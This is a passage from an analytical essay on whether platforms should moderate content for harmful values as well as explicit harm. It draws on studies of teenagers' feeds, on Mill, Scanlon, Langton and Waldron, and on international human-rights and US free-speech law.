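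Other researchers reduce the influence of users' preferences by creating fake accounts that do little except scroll. In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues (2026) set up 20 accounts on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, half registered as 13-year-olds and half as 18-year-olds. Each account scrolled through 300 videos, and some also searched for words such as "football" and "fasting". Harmful videos made up 7.8% to 15% of those shown to the younger accounts and 4.7% to 8.3% of those shown to the older ones, depending on the platform and whether the accounts searched. The gap is worrying, though the younger YouTube accounts had the least restrictive parental settings available.

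Most of these videos were in the lowest of three severity grades. High-severity videos made up less than 1% of what any group of accounts saw. The lowest grade included stand-up comedy about politics and a parody podcast that seemed to mock a hateful figure rather than promote his views. The harmful share is therefore a better measure of how often young users come across sensitive subjects than of how often they come across bad attitudes.

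Xue, Nishimine and colleagues define harm even more broadly in *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms*. They analysed 4,492 short videos that the same three platforms had recommended to fake accounts of 8- and 16-year-olds in 2023. A video counted as "mentally distressing" if at least one human coder thought so, for example because it implied that something was wrong with the viewer. Half of the 1,676 videos with usable captions met this standard, although across the whole collection, an average of only about 17% of a video's coders found it distressing. The distressing videos included frightening animals, luxury lifestyles and mental health awareness messages. Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary content can unintentionally make young viewers anxious, but they do not think platforms should remove it altogether.

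Some exposure studies also count material that platforms already forbid. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 videos with accounts in France, Italy and Sweden for *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether videos in a sample were harmful. It classed 24% to 28% of videos as harmful for accounts that had a stated age of 13 and only scrolled. In Sweden, nearly two-thirds of the harmful videos shown to these accounts fell into categories that TikTok prohibits for all ages. If that is right, much of the problem there is poor enforcement of explicit rules, not a lack of rules about values. But Gemini agreed only moderately with human annotators about what was harmful (kappa 0.42) and often disagreed with them about the category. Saffari and Pierri treat their rates as upper bounds on what real users see.

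Evidence on misogyny is less precise. For Plan International UK's *TikTok's drip-feed of misogyny forces boys and girls into separate online worlds* (2026), researchers created six TikTok accounts representing 13- to 16-year-olds and used each for up to 20 minutes a day over five days, without seeking out harmful content. The accounts representing boys received videos glorifying wealth and physical strength, along with misogynistic messages, mostly as jokes and memes. Six accounts are too few to estimate how common such videos are, and Plan International UK is a girls' rights charity that campaigns for stricter law. However, Eltaher and colleagues cite an earlier TikTok experiment in which the likelihood of encountering misogynistic content rose fourfold in five days, so the charity's finding is at least plausible.

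### Does the material change the people who see it?

Evidence of effects is weaker than evidence of exposure, and most of it concerns adults. In *#ForYou?*, Blackburn and Hogg (2024) showed 273 women aged 18 to 28 either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos. The women who watched the pro-anorexia videos had the larger drop in body satisfaction and became more accepting of society's beauty standards. But satisfaction also fell in the neutral group, so something other than the pro-anorexia message may have caused part of the drop. TikTok already restricts pro-anorexia videos, so the experiment supports the existing rule more than it supports extending it to content the rule allows.

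The review *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media* summarises an experiment by Pryde and Prichard that came closer to testing permitted content. The researchers showed 120 women aged 17 to 25 either "fitspiration" videos, which are meant to inspire viewers to get fit, or videos about art. The fitspiration group reported a worse mood and compared their appearance with other people's more than the art group did, but were no more dissatisfied with their bodies.

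The wider research is mixed. Kruger and colleagues found 22 experimental studies, some of which linked videos about fitness, dancing or eating to greater dissatisfaction. They also cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. In one, videos of ideal bodies on TikTok did more harm to body image than photographs on Instagram. The other found no significant association between the use of short-video services and body image. Both results can be true, because the first concerns a particular kind of content and the second concerns how much people use the services. If so, what teenagers watch matters more than how long they watch, which supports the case for judging content. However, the participants in this research were mostly young white women, and a single viewing session can't show whether small effects build up over months.

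In a survey of 1,440 people aged 7 to 17 for Plan International UK, 32% of girls and 23% of boys said that content they had seen online had stopped them from acting, dressing or behaving as they wanted. Their answers deserve some weight, but we cannot tell from them which content was responsible. Eltaher and colleagues suggest that repeated mild content may make young viewers less sensitive to harm, but they did not measure psychological effects and acknowledge that the evidence is largely correlational. The later discussion of public opinion covers experiments that change people's feeds and measure their attitudes.

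Even if the effects do accumulate, it doesn't follow that a platform should condemn the individual videos. If the damage comes from seeing many of them, the platform can show fewer, for example by not showing a teenager ten posts about bodies in a row. It would have to recognise a post's subject but not judge whether the post promotes a bad attitude, and other users could still see the post. This works less well for misogyny, because a limit on all videos about women or dating would be far too broad, so the moderator would have to judge the attitude.

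### What a post takes for granted

The philosopher Rae Langton describes how even a single remark can do harm through what it leaves unsaid. *Blocking as Counter-Speech* (2018) discusses presuppositions, which are claims that a remark takes for granted instead of stating. "Even George could win" presupposes that George is a weak candidate. If nobody objects, the conversation continues as though everyone had accepted this. Langton takes the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who called it accommodation. A listener can block it by asking "What do you mean, *even* George?", but only if she notices the presupposition and is willing to interrupt.

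A 1975 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni suggests that people can accept small presuppositions without noticing them. After watching a film of a car accident, students were more likely to report a broken headlight that was not in the film if they were asked about "the" broken headlight rather than "a" broken headlight.

Langton's account fits short videos well. Viewers can't interrupt a video, and an objection in the comments may reach few of the people who watch it. The pregnancy clip works as a joke only if viewers briefly accept the assumption that leaving a pregnant partner is unremarkable. In the no-children essay, the view and the reasons for it are explicit, so readers can dispute them. On Langton's account, the clip could be harder to resist than the essay, even though the essay's conclusion is far more radical.

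Langton is mainly concerned with hate speech and pornography, in which the hidden claim may be that some people are inferior or that others may mistreat them. Many other kinds of speech also carry hidden claims. An advertisement that shows a father collecting his children from school takes for granted that fathers do this, and many people would welcome the assumption. Presupposition can explain how a post conveys a value, but not whether the value is harmful. People can also go along with a joke without believing its premise afterwards. Langton's essay is about how listeners can answer back, so it supports making hidden claims explicit at least as much as suppressing them.

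In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that hate speech undermines an assurance that a decent society gives the members of every group: that they can work, shop and walk the streets as equals. A public sign telling people not to serve Muslims warns Muslims that they can't rely on equal treatment, and it shows people who share the hostility that others agree with them. The sign can do this damage without persuading anyone, and the damage can build up from many small contributions. Waldron distinguishes this loss of standing from offence, which he does not think the law should prevent.

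His argument extends easily to coded harm. Hostile readers learn from the coded post that others share their hostility, and the post threatens Muslims' assurance as soon as they understand the nickname. Even if they never do, the message to hostile readers may be enough to bring a crowd to the mosque.

Beyond hate, the argument covers only content that denies a group's equal standing. A feed full of memes about women being unfit for work arguably does that, at least if such memes are common enough to shape what women expect from other people. The pregnancy clip is harder to judge because it might imply that nobody owes pregnant women anything, or it might just make one irresponsible man look relaxed. The fasting video doesn't deny anyone's standing. Parents might feel insulted by the no-children essay, but the argument doesn't cover offence, and Waldron allows people to attack a group's beliefs.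 His book defends laws against vilifying people but gives little support to a general power to correct attitudes.

### No feed is neutral

A recommendation system has to rank some videos above others. If it favours videos that keep people watching, it also favours whatever attitudes those videos convey. Kruger and colleagues describe research suggesting that TikTok's system responds more to how long people watch a video than to whether they like it, and that users with eating disorders are therefore shown videos that could worsen their condition. In Meta's study, the teenagers who felt worst about themselves saw more material about mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. It made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers. The argument is that, because a feed is never neutral, a platform might as well promote good values.

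The premise is correct, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), accepted that no state can be neutral in its effects on different ways of life, but he thought a state could still avoid aiming to favour one of them. A town's bus timetable may suit one church's services better than another's, but this does not entitle the town council to choose a religion. Similarly, a company takes a side on how people ought to live when it downranks the no-children essay because it wants people to have more children, but not when its ranking system happens to spread extreme diets.

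A company is less able to excuse the tilt as unintended once it has measured it and decided to keep it. Meta's researchers had told the company what its most vulnerable teenage users were seeing. This knowledge gives a platform a reason to correct its system, and it can do so without a list of approved attitudes. The company could give less weight to viewing time and more to what users say they want to see. It could also let users turn off personalised recommendations, as Instagram began to do for American teenagers in December 2026 under a legal settlement, according to *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026).

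Any replacement ranking method would also favor some values over others. But a platform can still choose between methods for reasons that users with different values could accept, and "users asked for this" meets that standard better than "our staff approve of it".

### A service may choose its character

A forum for people recovering from anorexia can refuse posts that praise fasting, and a children's channel can leave out jokes about abandoning a pregnant partner. Neither has to prove that the content harms anyone. Members and parents chose the service partly because of what it leaves out. This is the simplest argument for values moderation, since it relies on people's freedom to associate and to publish what they like.

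Large platforms already do something similar for young users. Eltaher and colleagues found that YouTube's parental settings for under-16s range from approved content only to almost everything an adult can see. In 2025, Meta announced that it would try to match what it shows minors to the standards for PG-13 films. Many young people would welcome more of this in general terms. In Plan International UK's survey, 62% of those aged 11 to 17 wanted social media companies to do more to remove harmful content.

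How far the argument applies to a whole platform depends on the platform's size and on users' alternatives. Someone whose post the recovery forum rejects can publish it elsewhere and lose little. But Xue and colleagues cite a figure of 2.35 billion monthly users for Instagram's short-video service in 2023. Most of them probably joined because their friends or customers were there, not because they shared the company's view of a good life. Kruger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask people to stop using TikTok, even over a risk to their health. A rule about values on such a platform affects people who never agreed to it and can't easily leave.

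An outlet's size doesn't determine whether people have alternatives to it. A national newspaper may have millions of readers who can easily buy a different paper, while a resident who can't post on a village's only noticeboard may have no other way to reach the neighbours, even though few people read it. A dominant platform has a large audience and also lacks substitutes, so it has the weakest claim to impose a character on everyone.

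A platform has a stronger claim to offer a particular character as an option, especially to children. To do that, it has to know which users are children, and most services rely on the age users enter. If it can't tell, it must either expose some children to adult content or apply children's standards to some adults. Users also need to know what character they are choosing, which is difficult when the platform enforces it through unannounced downranking.

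### Which posts do the arguments reach?

| Argument | Posts it reaches | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers adapt | The coded post | It reaches the fasting video only if the video disguises a message that an eating-disorder rule already forbids |
| Small harms add up | The fasting video, and possibly the pregnancy clip | It depends on how many similar videos a person sees, and direct evidence of accumulation is lacking |
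| Hidden presuppositions (Langton) | The coded post and the pregnancy clip, and possibly the fasting video | Someone must separately show that the hidden claim is harmful |
| Equal standing (Waldron) | The mosque post and the coded post | It reaches the pregnancy clip only if the clip degrades women or pregnant people as a group |
| No feed is neutral | All five or none | It would equally permit action against posts with the opposite message |
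| A service may choose its character | Any of the five | It is strong for a service that people chose for its character and weak for a dominant platform |

A ban on incitement already covers the mosque post, so none of these arguments is needed there. Only the last two apply to the no-children essay, and neither depends on showing that the essay harms anyone.

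## Why might moderation stop at explicit harm?

The no-children essay contains no threats and openly argues for a view that most people reject. Philosophers developed the theory of free expression largely to protect people who argue for such views. Their arguments offer less support for allowing the fasting video and the pregnancy clip, and almost none for allowing the coded post.

### Mill on the fallibility of censors

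In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that people who silence an opinion may be silencing the truth. They feel sure that it is false, but earlier generations felt just as sure about opinions that turned out to be right. Mill accepts that governments must act on judgements that may be wrong, as they do when they levy taxes and fight wars, but he denies that this entitles them to silence opinions they judge pernicious. He argues that we may rely on a belief only because other people have had every chance to refute it and have failed. A health ministry can therefore warn against extreme fasting, but if it silences its critics, it loses its reason to be confident in the warning.

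Mill thinks that false opinions are useful too, because people who never hear a true belief challenged hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". Students of geometry don't need opponents, since all the argument is on one side, but defending a moral or political view mostly means answering objections. If every platform buried essays like the no-children one, people who believe in having children might still be right, but fewer of them could explain why.

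The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points out that Mill is making a comparative claim, that open discussion finds the truth more reliably than an arbiter who suppresses what he thinks false. The argument doesn't assume that truth wins in the end. Mill calls that idea a "pleasant falsehood" and lists religious movements that persecution wiped out. Evidence that people reason badly doesn't refute his claim, because the arbiter is also a person, or a model that people trained.

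The argument is weaker for content that gives no reasons, such as the pregnancy clip, because there is nothing to refute. Mill separately defends "experiments of living", in which people learn what a way of life is worth by watching others try it. That defence applies better to the influencer's fasting than to a joke about leaving someone.

### Is diffuse cultural harm really harm?

Mill's harm principle allows society to interfere with an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others. Speech often affects others. In *J. S. Mill's doctrine of freedom of expression* (2005), Jonathan Riley reads Mill as holding that society may regulate expression but should normally leave it alone unless the damage is severe.

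In Mill's own example, a newspaper may print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish someone who delivers the same opinion to an excited mob outside a corn-dealer's house. The mob, unlike the newspaper's readers, has no time to hear a reply before someone gets hurt. The mosque post and the coded post resemble the speech to the mob, although a moderator cannot easily tell whether a post's readers are around the corner or two hundred miles away.

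Values moderation usually concerns something less definite. Mill separates "a definite risk of damage" from "constructive injury", harm to society in general from conduct that breaks no specific duty and hurts no identifiable person. He thinks society can bear constructive injury for the sake of freedom. In a case close to the pregnancy clip, he says a man who spends so recklessly that he can't support his family may deserve punishment for failing his family, but not for the spending. On this reasoning, society could act against a man who deserts his partner and child, but not against the person who made the clip, who hasn't deserted anyone.

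Mill also considers the objection that bad behaviour corrupts by example. He replies that when the behaviour mainly hurts the person himself, the example should do more good than harm, because onlookers also see its painful results. This argument is weak when applied to an edited video, because the fasting influencer decides what viewers see and can show the discipline but leave out the fainting.

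Some diffuse harm could still qualify as harm in Mill's sense. If experiments showed that repeatedly watching fasting videos led a measurable share of viewers to starve themselves, that would be a definite risk, even if nobody could name the victims in advance. Mill would then ask whether discussion could prevent the harm, and harm that builds up over months leaves plenty of time for discussion. But that time helps only if the replies reach the same viewers, and a feed that shows someone fifty fasting videos may never show her a doctor's answer.

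If that viewer is 13, Mill's argument doesn't rule out moderating the videos. He excludes children from his principle and says that others must protect them from their own actions as well as from injury by other people. Much of the evidence for values moderation concerns teenagers, so his case and the case for protecting minors conflict less than they seem to.

### Scanlon on persuasion

In 1972, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to defend free expression without relying on the benefits of discussion. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* set out his principle that two harms can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression. One is that people come to hold false beliefs. The other is the harm people do because the expression convinced them that some act was worth doing.

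Scanlon based this on a view of political authority. People who regard themselves as equal, autonomous and rational must decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for action, so they could not accept a government that kept arguments from them because they might find them convincing.

Scanlon's principle excludes certain reasons for a restriction, so the same restriction can be acceptable for one reason and unacceptable for another. A ban on threats easily satisfies the principle, because a threat frightens its target whether or not it changes anyone's opinion. Values moderation usually relies on the reason Scanlon excludes. Li and colleagues object to videos that promote or normalise bad values, meaning that viewers may come to share those values. The conflict is strongest for the no-children essay, which could have an effect only by persuading people.

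Incitement is a problem for the principle. If the mosque post led to an attack, it would do so by convincing readers that attacking was worthwhile, which is the second harm on Scanlon's list. He tried to avoid this problem by distinguishing speech that gives people reasons from speech that gives them means, orders or signals. The coded post names a street and a day, so it works partly as a signal. The mosque post only urges, so it is harder to exclude. The lecture notes also include an example that casts doubt on the distinction, in which someone tells a robber about a bank's weak security and so gives her both a means and a reason.

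Supporters of values moderation can use the same distinction. Women in Blackburn and Hogg's experiment felt worse about their bodies after a single viewing of pro-anorexia videos, which doesn't look like the result of weighing reasons. If the fasting video works by provoking comparison and shame, a platform that limits it isn't suppressing an argument. This reply is stronger for images and music than for essays, and it depends on evidence about how a particular kind of content works.

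Scanlon later gave up the 1972 principle as a general rule. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls his appeal to autonomy "implausibly broad". Taken literally, it would stop a government from banning false advertisements on the ground that people might believe them. He now starts from the interests that free expression serves, and asks whether giving someone the power to restrict a kind of speech would threaten those interests. A power to suppress political falsehoods plainly would threaten them, but a power to punish false advertising might not, and might even help the people who hear the advertisements.

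The revised theory permits more regulation than the old one, but it gives a new reason to worry about values moderation. One interest on Scanlon's list is taking part in how a society's informal customs and attitudes change. He imagines a state law banning *Brokeback Mountain*, a film about two men in love, because it shows homosexuality in a favourable light. The law would be wrong even if no vote on gay rights were coming, because people are entitled to influence one another's attitudes as well as their laws. A moderator that downranks attitudes to family or sex that it disapproves of interferes with that influence.

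Scanlon also lists the interests of audiences, including being well placed to decide what to think. A viewer whose feed consists largely of fasting videos is badly placed to judge fasting. That is a reason to vary her feed, and it applies equally to a feed that contains only praise of large families.

### Vague rules and cautious speakers

A creator can usually tell whether she has threatened someone, but she will find it much harder to tell whether a sketch promotes "distorted" values. Li and colleagues' annotators received training before they applied that category, which ordinary creators do not get.

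Legal theorists call the result a chilling effect, in which people avoid speech that the rule allows because they fear somebody will misapply it. Suppose a creator gains $b$ from posting a video and would lose $c$ if penalized. She will post only if she thinks the probability of a penalty, $p$, is below $b/c$. If losing her account would mean losing fifty times what one video earns her, a 2% risk is enough to stop her. A clear rule keeps $p$ close to zero for permitted videos, while a vague one raises it for every video on a sensitive subject. Mild penalties should chill less, because a creator who risks only the audience for one video loses little by posting it.

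Studies of real behaviour support parts of this account. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance, though reading them was legal. Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had removed, and 37% said they did not understand why, so they are unlikely to have foreseen the removal.

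Other studies looked for changes in behaviour and found none. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. Making offensive content less visible did not significantly change how often people visited, what they read or how much they posted. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) examined what happened after X stopped showing who had liked a post. Likes on risky posts did not rise, which suggests that few users had been holding back out of fear for their reputations.

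These findings are compatible with Penney's. His readers may have feared their government, while the Nextdoor trials tested lower visibility, a much milder penalty than a ban. The X study concerned likes and disapproval from other users, rather than posts and disapproval from a moderator. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that moderation can reduce harmful behaviour but may also alter participation, with effects that differ widely between users. None of this work tested a vague rule about values that carried serious penalties. Such a rule would probably chill some speech, but the existing evidence doesn't show how much, and the Nextdoor result suggests that quiet downranking would chill less than critics fear.

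A platform could reduce the chilling effect of a values rule by publishing examples of what the rule covers and acting only on clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related legal strategy, in which lawmakers deliberately leave some harmful speech unrestricted to give lawful speakers a margin of safety. But a values rule may have few clear cases. People may also stop posting if they receive abuse whenever they do, so a narrow rule against abuse can leave more people willing to speak.

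### Showing an attitude is not endorsing it

Satire, fiction, testimony and journalism all show people behaving badly, so a moderator that looks for bad values will find them in work that criticises those values. The pregnancy clip could be any of these without a change to a single frame.

The joke might be sincere, meaning the creator thinks a man who leaves has made a sensible escape and expects viewers to laugh along. A values rule is meant to catch sincere jokes of this kind.

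The clip might be satire. The creator plays the man as a fool whose excuses get worse with every line, and her regular viewers know that she specialises in playing selfish boyfriends. If it is satire, removing it suppresses criticism of the attitude the platform wanted to discourage. The rules behind X-Value, the test of values judgements described earlier, would reject the clip because they never accept sarcasm.

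The video might be testimony. The woman who posted it may be acting out what her former partner said to her, in the cheerful voice he used. If she explains this in a comment under the video, a system that examines only images and sound would miss the explanation. Removing the video would then silence someone who suffered the harm.

A post may also share content to report on it rather than promote it. For example, a charity for single parents might repost someone else's clip with the caption "This is what our sons are watching". The charity has to show the clip to make its point. Fiction can be similarly hard to judge from one episode, because a character may leave in the first and regret it in the sixth.

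Since the frames and sounds are identical, a moderator that judges only the video must treat all of these alike. It will either leave up the sincere joke or remove the other versions with it. More context would help, and some AI moderators already receive an account's biography and recent posts. But the verdict then depends partly on who is speaking, so an established comedian would get the benefit of the doubt over a new account with the same joke. Context also doesn't determine how viewers interpret a clip, and men who agree with the character may share the satire approvingly.

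Rules against explicit harm face this problem too, since journalists quote threats and publish footage of attacks, but it is easier to handle there. A platform can put a warning screen over a bloody video regardless of why someone posted it, because the blood itself may distress viewers. In the pregnancy clip, the only possible offence is the attitude, so if the moderator misreads the attitude, it had no reason to act.

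### The same tool in an opponent's hands

Mill warns about sincere censors using the example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he chose because he considered him one of the best rulers in history. Marcus persecuted Christians because he sincerely believed Christianity would dissolve society. Mill argues that anyone who wants to punish opinions should first ask whether they are wiser and better than Marcus was.

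*On Liberty* is an unintended example of the human fallibility that Mill wrote about so carefully, because he was certain about which peoples did not yet deserve liberty. He exempts what he calls "backward states of society" from his principle and says that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improves them. Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

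People who support a power to moderate values can test it by imagining that their opponents hold it. A platform might have a rule against content that "promotes distorted values about family life". One owner applies it to the pregnancy clip and to videos saying that wives should obey their husbands. A new owner then applies the same wording to the no-children essay and to cheerful videos by unmarried parents. If the AI moderator works from a written policy, the new owner only has to edit a few definitions, instead of persuading thousands of human reviewers to reverse their habits.

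An opponent who inherits a rule against threats can abuse it less easily than a rule about values. He can enforce it unfairly, but he still has to point to something that looks like a threat, and outsiders can check whether it does. The difference is only one of degree, because rules against harm can be abused too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that governments have used bans on dangerous sedition to suppress legitimate protest against wars.

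A hostile successor could write a values rule even if none existed, especially now that writing one takes so little work, so supporters of such rules would be partly right to call restraint naive. But an existing rule also gives the successor trained staff, labelled examples and users who are used to the practice. It also makes it harder for its creators to object in principle when somebody else uses it.

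People on opposite sides of most political arguments would probably accept some rules about values, such as a rule against encouraging teenagers to starve themselves, even if the other side enforced them. But hardly anyone who wants to discourage essays against having children would accept a power to discourage essays in favour of having them.

### Do these arguments bind private companies?

The main general objection is that free-expression theory limits governments, and platforms are private companies. A newspaper may reject an article because its editors dislike the opinion, and few people think this violates the writer's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that Facebook could likewise become a Buddhist forum and promote only Buddhist ideas. A platform can't imprison anyone, and its users can still speak elsewhere.

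This objection defeats Scanlon's 1972 argument as applied to platforms, because that argument depends on what citizens can accept from a state that claims authority over them, and Instagram claims no such authority. The objection is much weaker against Mill, who feared social pressure at least as much as law. He wrote that society can practise a tyranny that "leaves fewer means of escape" than many kinds of political oppression. He thought that for people whose income depends on others' goodwill, losing their livelihood was as effective a punishment as prison. A creator who lives on advertising revenue and loses it over an attitude in her videos is in much the same position.

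However, Mill did not think that private people must treat all opinions equally. He says we may avoid someone whose conduct we dislike and warn others against him. If Mill's argument required every private body to be neutral, a recovery forum would have to admit praise of fasting. New Ideal's *Free Speech as a Right and a Way of Life*, a critical essay from the Ayn Rand Institute, describes modern followers of Mill as wanting similar neutrality from employers, who would hire and promote without regard to employees' opinions on controversial issues.

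Mill's argument also applies to a dominant platform because it lacks substitutes, which is the same fact that weakened its claim to choose its own character. A person who avoids a speaker leaves others free to listen, but a dominant platform that downranks her makes that choice for nearly everyone she could have reached, including people who wanted to hear from her. Scanlon's later theory supports the same conclusion because it starts from people's interest in having access to means of expression, which companies can damage just as governments can. Howard and Simpson (2026), in *Free Speech*, describe free speech as increasingly dependent on the companies that host and arrange public communication.

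People disagree about how much this requires of a platform. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that large platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral as a state. Given his view of what states may do, platforms would have to allow much of the hate speech and pornography they now ban, which few users would welcome. A weaker position seems more plausible. On this view, a dominant platform does something like a government's job, so it owes users published rules, reasons for its decisions and a way to appeal, and it needs a better justification than its own taste before it restricts an opinion. A smaller service with real competitors owes its users less.

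The arguments allow persuasion, even on dominant platforms. Mill thought people should reason with others, warn them and even plead with them, so his view gives no reason to object when a platform recommends a doctor's video on fasting or lets users filter out jokes about pregnancy.

### Explicit-harm rules take sides too

A platform does not become neutral by stopping at explicit harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates rules that ban a topic from rules that ban one view of it, and many familiar moderation rules ban a view. A typical hate-speech rule forbids users to say that a religious group is inferior but allows them to say that it is equal. A rule against promoting anorexia permits videos that condemn it. Both rules restrict a viewpoint, partly because people might adopt it.

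A defender of these rules therefore can't rely on viewpoint neutrality alone. He must also argue that the damage is serious enough to justify an exception, as Waldron does for attacks on a group's equal standing. He then can't reject values rules merely because they take a side. He can still ask for evidence of the same quality, which would be hard to provide for the pregnancy clip and the no-children essay.

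Even a neutrally worded rule can favour one side when people apply it. Mill wrote that people wanted to restrain abusive language against prevailing opinions but praised it as honest zeal when it was used against unpopular ones. A platform can test an AI moderator for this bias with Fasching and Lelkes's method, which changes only the group that a sentence attacks.

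## What do human-rights law and the law of democracies allow?

More than 170 countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty that limits how governments may restrict speech. China has signed it but not ratified it. Article 19 protects ideas of every kind, even deeply offensive ones. Under Article 19(3), a state may restrict expression only through a clear law, and only if the restriction is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals, and is proportionate to that aim.

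The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, interprets these conditions in *General comment No. 34* (2011). A law must be precise enough for people to adjust their behaviour to it, and it may not give officials "unfettered discretion". The state must use the least intrusive measure that would work, and it must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the particular expression and the threat.

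The treaty binds governments, not companies. But the committee says governments must also protect people from private acts that impair free expression, as far as the right can apply between private parties. Meta's Oversight Board judges the company's decisions by the three conditions, using Meta's published rules in place of a law.

### Two draft rules

Suppose a government is considering two rules for platforms. The incitement rule would ban urging violence against people because of their religion, race or nationality. The values rule would ban promoting "unhealthy values."

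The incitement rule is reasonably clear, and it protects public order and the rights of others. Applying it to the mosque post also meets the requirement of a direct connection, since the post urged an attack while rioters were already attacking mosques. The rule might not meet that requirement if it were used against an angry joke with no likely effect. The committee requires both the law and the way officials apply it to be proportionate.

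The values rule fails the first condition, because a creator can't know which values the government considers unhealthy. The committee has a similar worry about offences of "praising", "glorifying" or "justifying" terrorism, and says lawmakers should define these offences clearly. The values rule is vaguer still, because those offences at least specify what people may not praise.

A government could fix the vagueness by listing the attitudes it has in mind, such as "that it is acceptable to leave a pregnant partner" and "that people should not have children". Creators would then know what the rule covered, but the government would have to defend each item separately. It would struggle to justify restricting the no-children essay. The committee says that the treaty does not permit a general ban on erroneous opinions, and that it is never necessary to penalise a publisher solely for criticising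 the government or the social system it favours. In a country whose government campaigns for larger families, the essay is that kind of criticism.

The test allows some restrictions based on gradual harm. The committee accepted Canada's decision to move a teacher out of the classroom after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the move protected children of that faith in the school district. The committee did not require proof that a particular pupil had been attacked. But the case involved identifiable children, a person with authority over them and a measure that left him free to publish.

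A narrow rule about the fasting video could be justified on public-health grounds. "Do not encourage minors to go without food for days" is clear and serves a listed aim. Whether the rule is necessary would depend on evidence that such videos change what young viewers do, and that evidence is still limited. Restricting the video to adults would be more proportionate than deleting it. Downranking is also less intrusive than deletion, but a government order to downrank under unpublished criteria would fail the first condition, however mild the penalty.

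### The Rabat factors

Article 20 of the treaty requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Experts who met in Morocco in 2012 agreed on six factors for deciding when such speech is serious enough to be a crime. Their Rabat Plan of Action appears in the *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). Under later UN guidance, speech must satisfy all six factors.

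| Factor | What a court considers | The coded post |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Political and social conditions at the time | Far more dangerous in a week of riots than in a quiet one |
| Speaker | Standing with the audience | The organiser of earlier protests matters more than an unknown account |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; recklessness is not enough | A disguised message suggests intent, unless the author is quoting somebody |
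| Content and form | How provocative and direct the speech is | Indirect wording, but a named street and day |
| Extent | Reach, and whether the audience could act | A small local group may be worse than a large distant one |
| Likelihood | A reasonable probability of action, including how soon | Saturday is close |

An AI moderator that receives only the text of a post can judge its content and form and guess at intent. It needs other information to assess the remaining factors. A platform may reasonably remove a post on weaker evidence than a court would need to imprison its author, but a moderator that ignores context will treat the same words the same way whether they are used in a riot or a history lesson.

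The plan also separates criminal speech from speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty, and from speech that deserves no penalty but "still raises concern in terms of tolerance, civility and respect". The pregnancy clip belongs in the last group, if it belongs in any. For speech of that kind, the plan recommends education, dialogue and having public figures speak out.

It gives a practical reason for keeping the groups apart. The experts found that states widely failed to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A broader law may therefore not protect the people it was written for.

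### What can "public morals" justify?

A defender of the values rule would probably rely on public morals, since no other aim on the list fits the whole rule. The Human Rights Committee accepted that justification in 1982 when it upheld Finland's restrictions on broadcasts about homosexuality, reasoning that morals differ widely and national authorities need some discretion. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty with a similar test, upheld Britain's seizure of a handbook for schoolchildren that included frank advice about sex. The European court still gives governments a "margin of appreciation", meaning some room to judge what local morals require.

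The committee has since become stricter. *General comment No. 34* rejects the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression. It also says that limits meant to protect morals must rest on principles "not deriving exclusively from a single tradition", and must respect universal human rights and non-discrimination. In 2012 the committee applied this standard in *Fedotova v. Russian Federation* and found a violation. Russian authorities had fined a woman for displaying posters near a school, one of which read "Homosexuality is normal".

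The single-tradition requirement is a problem for lists of approved values drawn up by one government or party. It may be less of a problem for restricting the pregnancy clip, because most moral and religious traditions condemn a man who deserts his pregnant partner. Restricting the no-children essay is harder to justify, since several religions honour people who choose celibacy.

But wide agreement about a moral principle doesn't make a restriction necessary. The government would still have to connect the clip to actual desertions and show that a milder response, such as a campaign about fathers' responsibilities, would not work. Protecting public morals is an additional permitted aim, but a restriction that pursues it must still meet the other conditions.

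### Viewpoint discrimination in the United States

American law is stricter with governments. The First Amendment generally forbids them to restrict speech because of the opinion it expresses, and the Supreme Court has applied this even to views that demean people for their race or religion. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. The mosque post might qualify during a riot. The coded post is less certain to qualify, particularly if its author wrote it days before any violence. The United States joined the Covenant with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict protected speech.

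A federal or state version of the values rule would almost certainly be unconstitutional, and might be even if it applied only to children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression but not that they caused it. Much of the research on short videos also shows only correlation.

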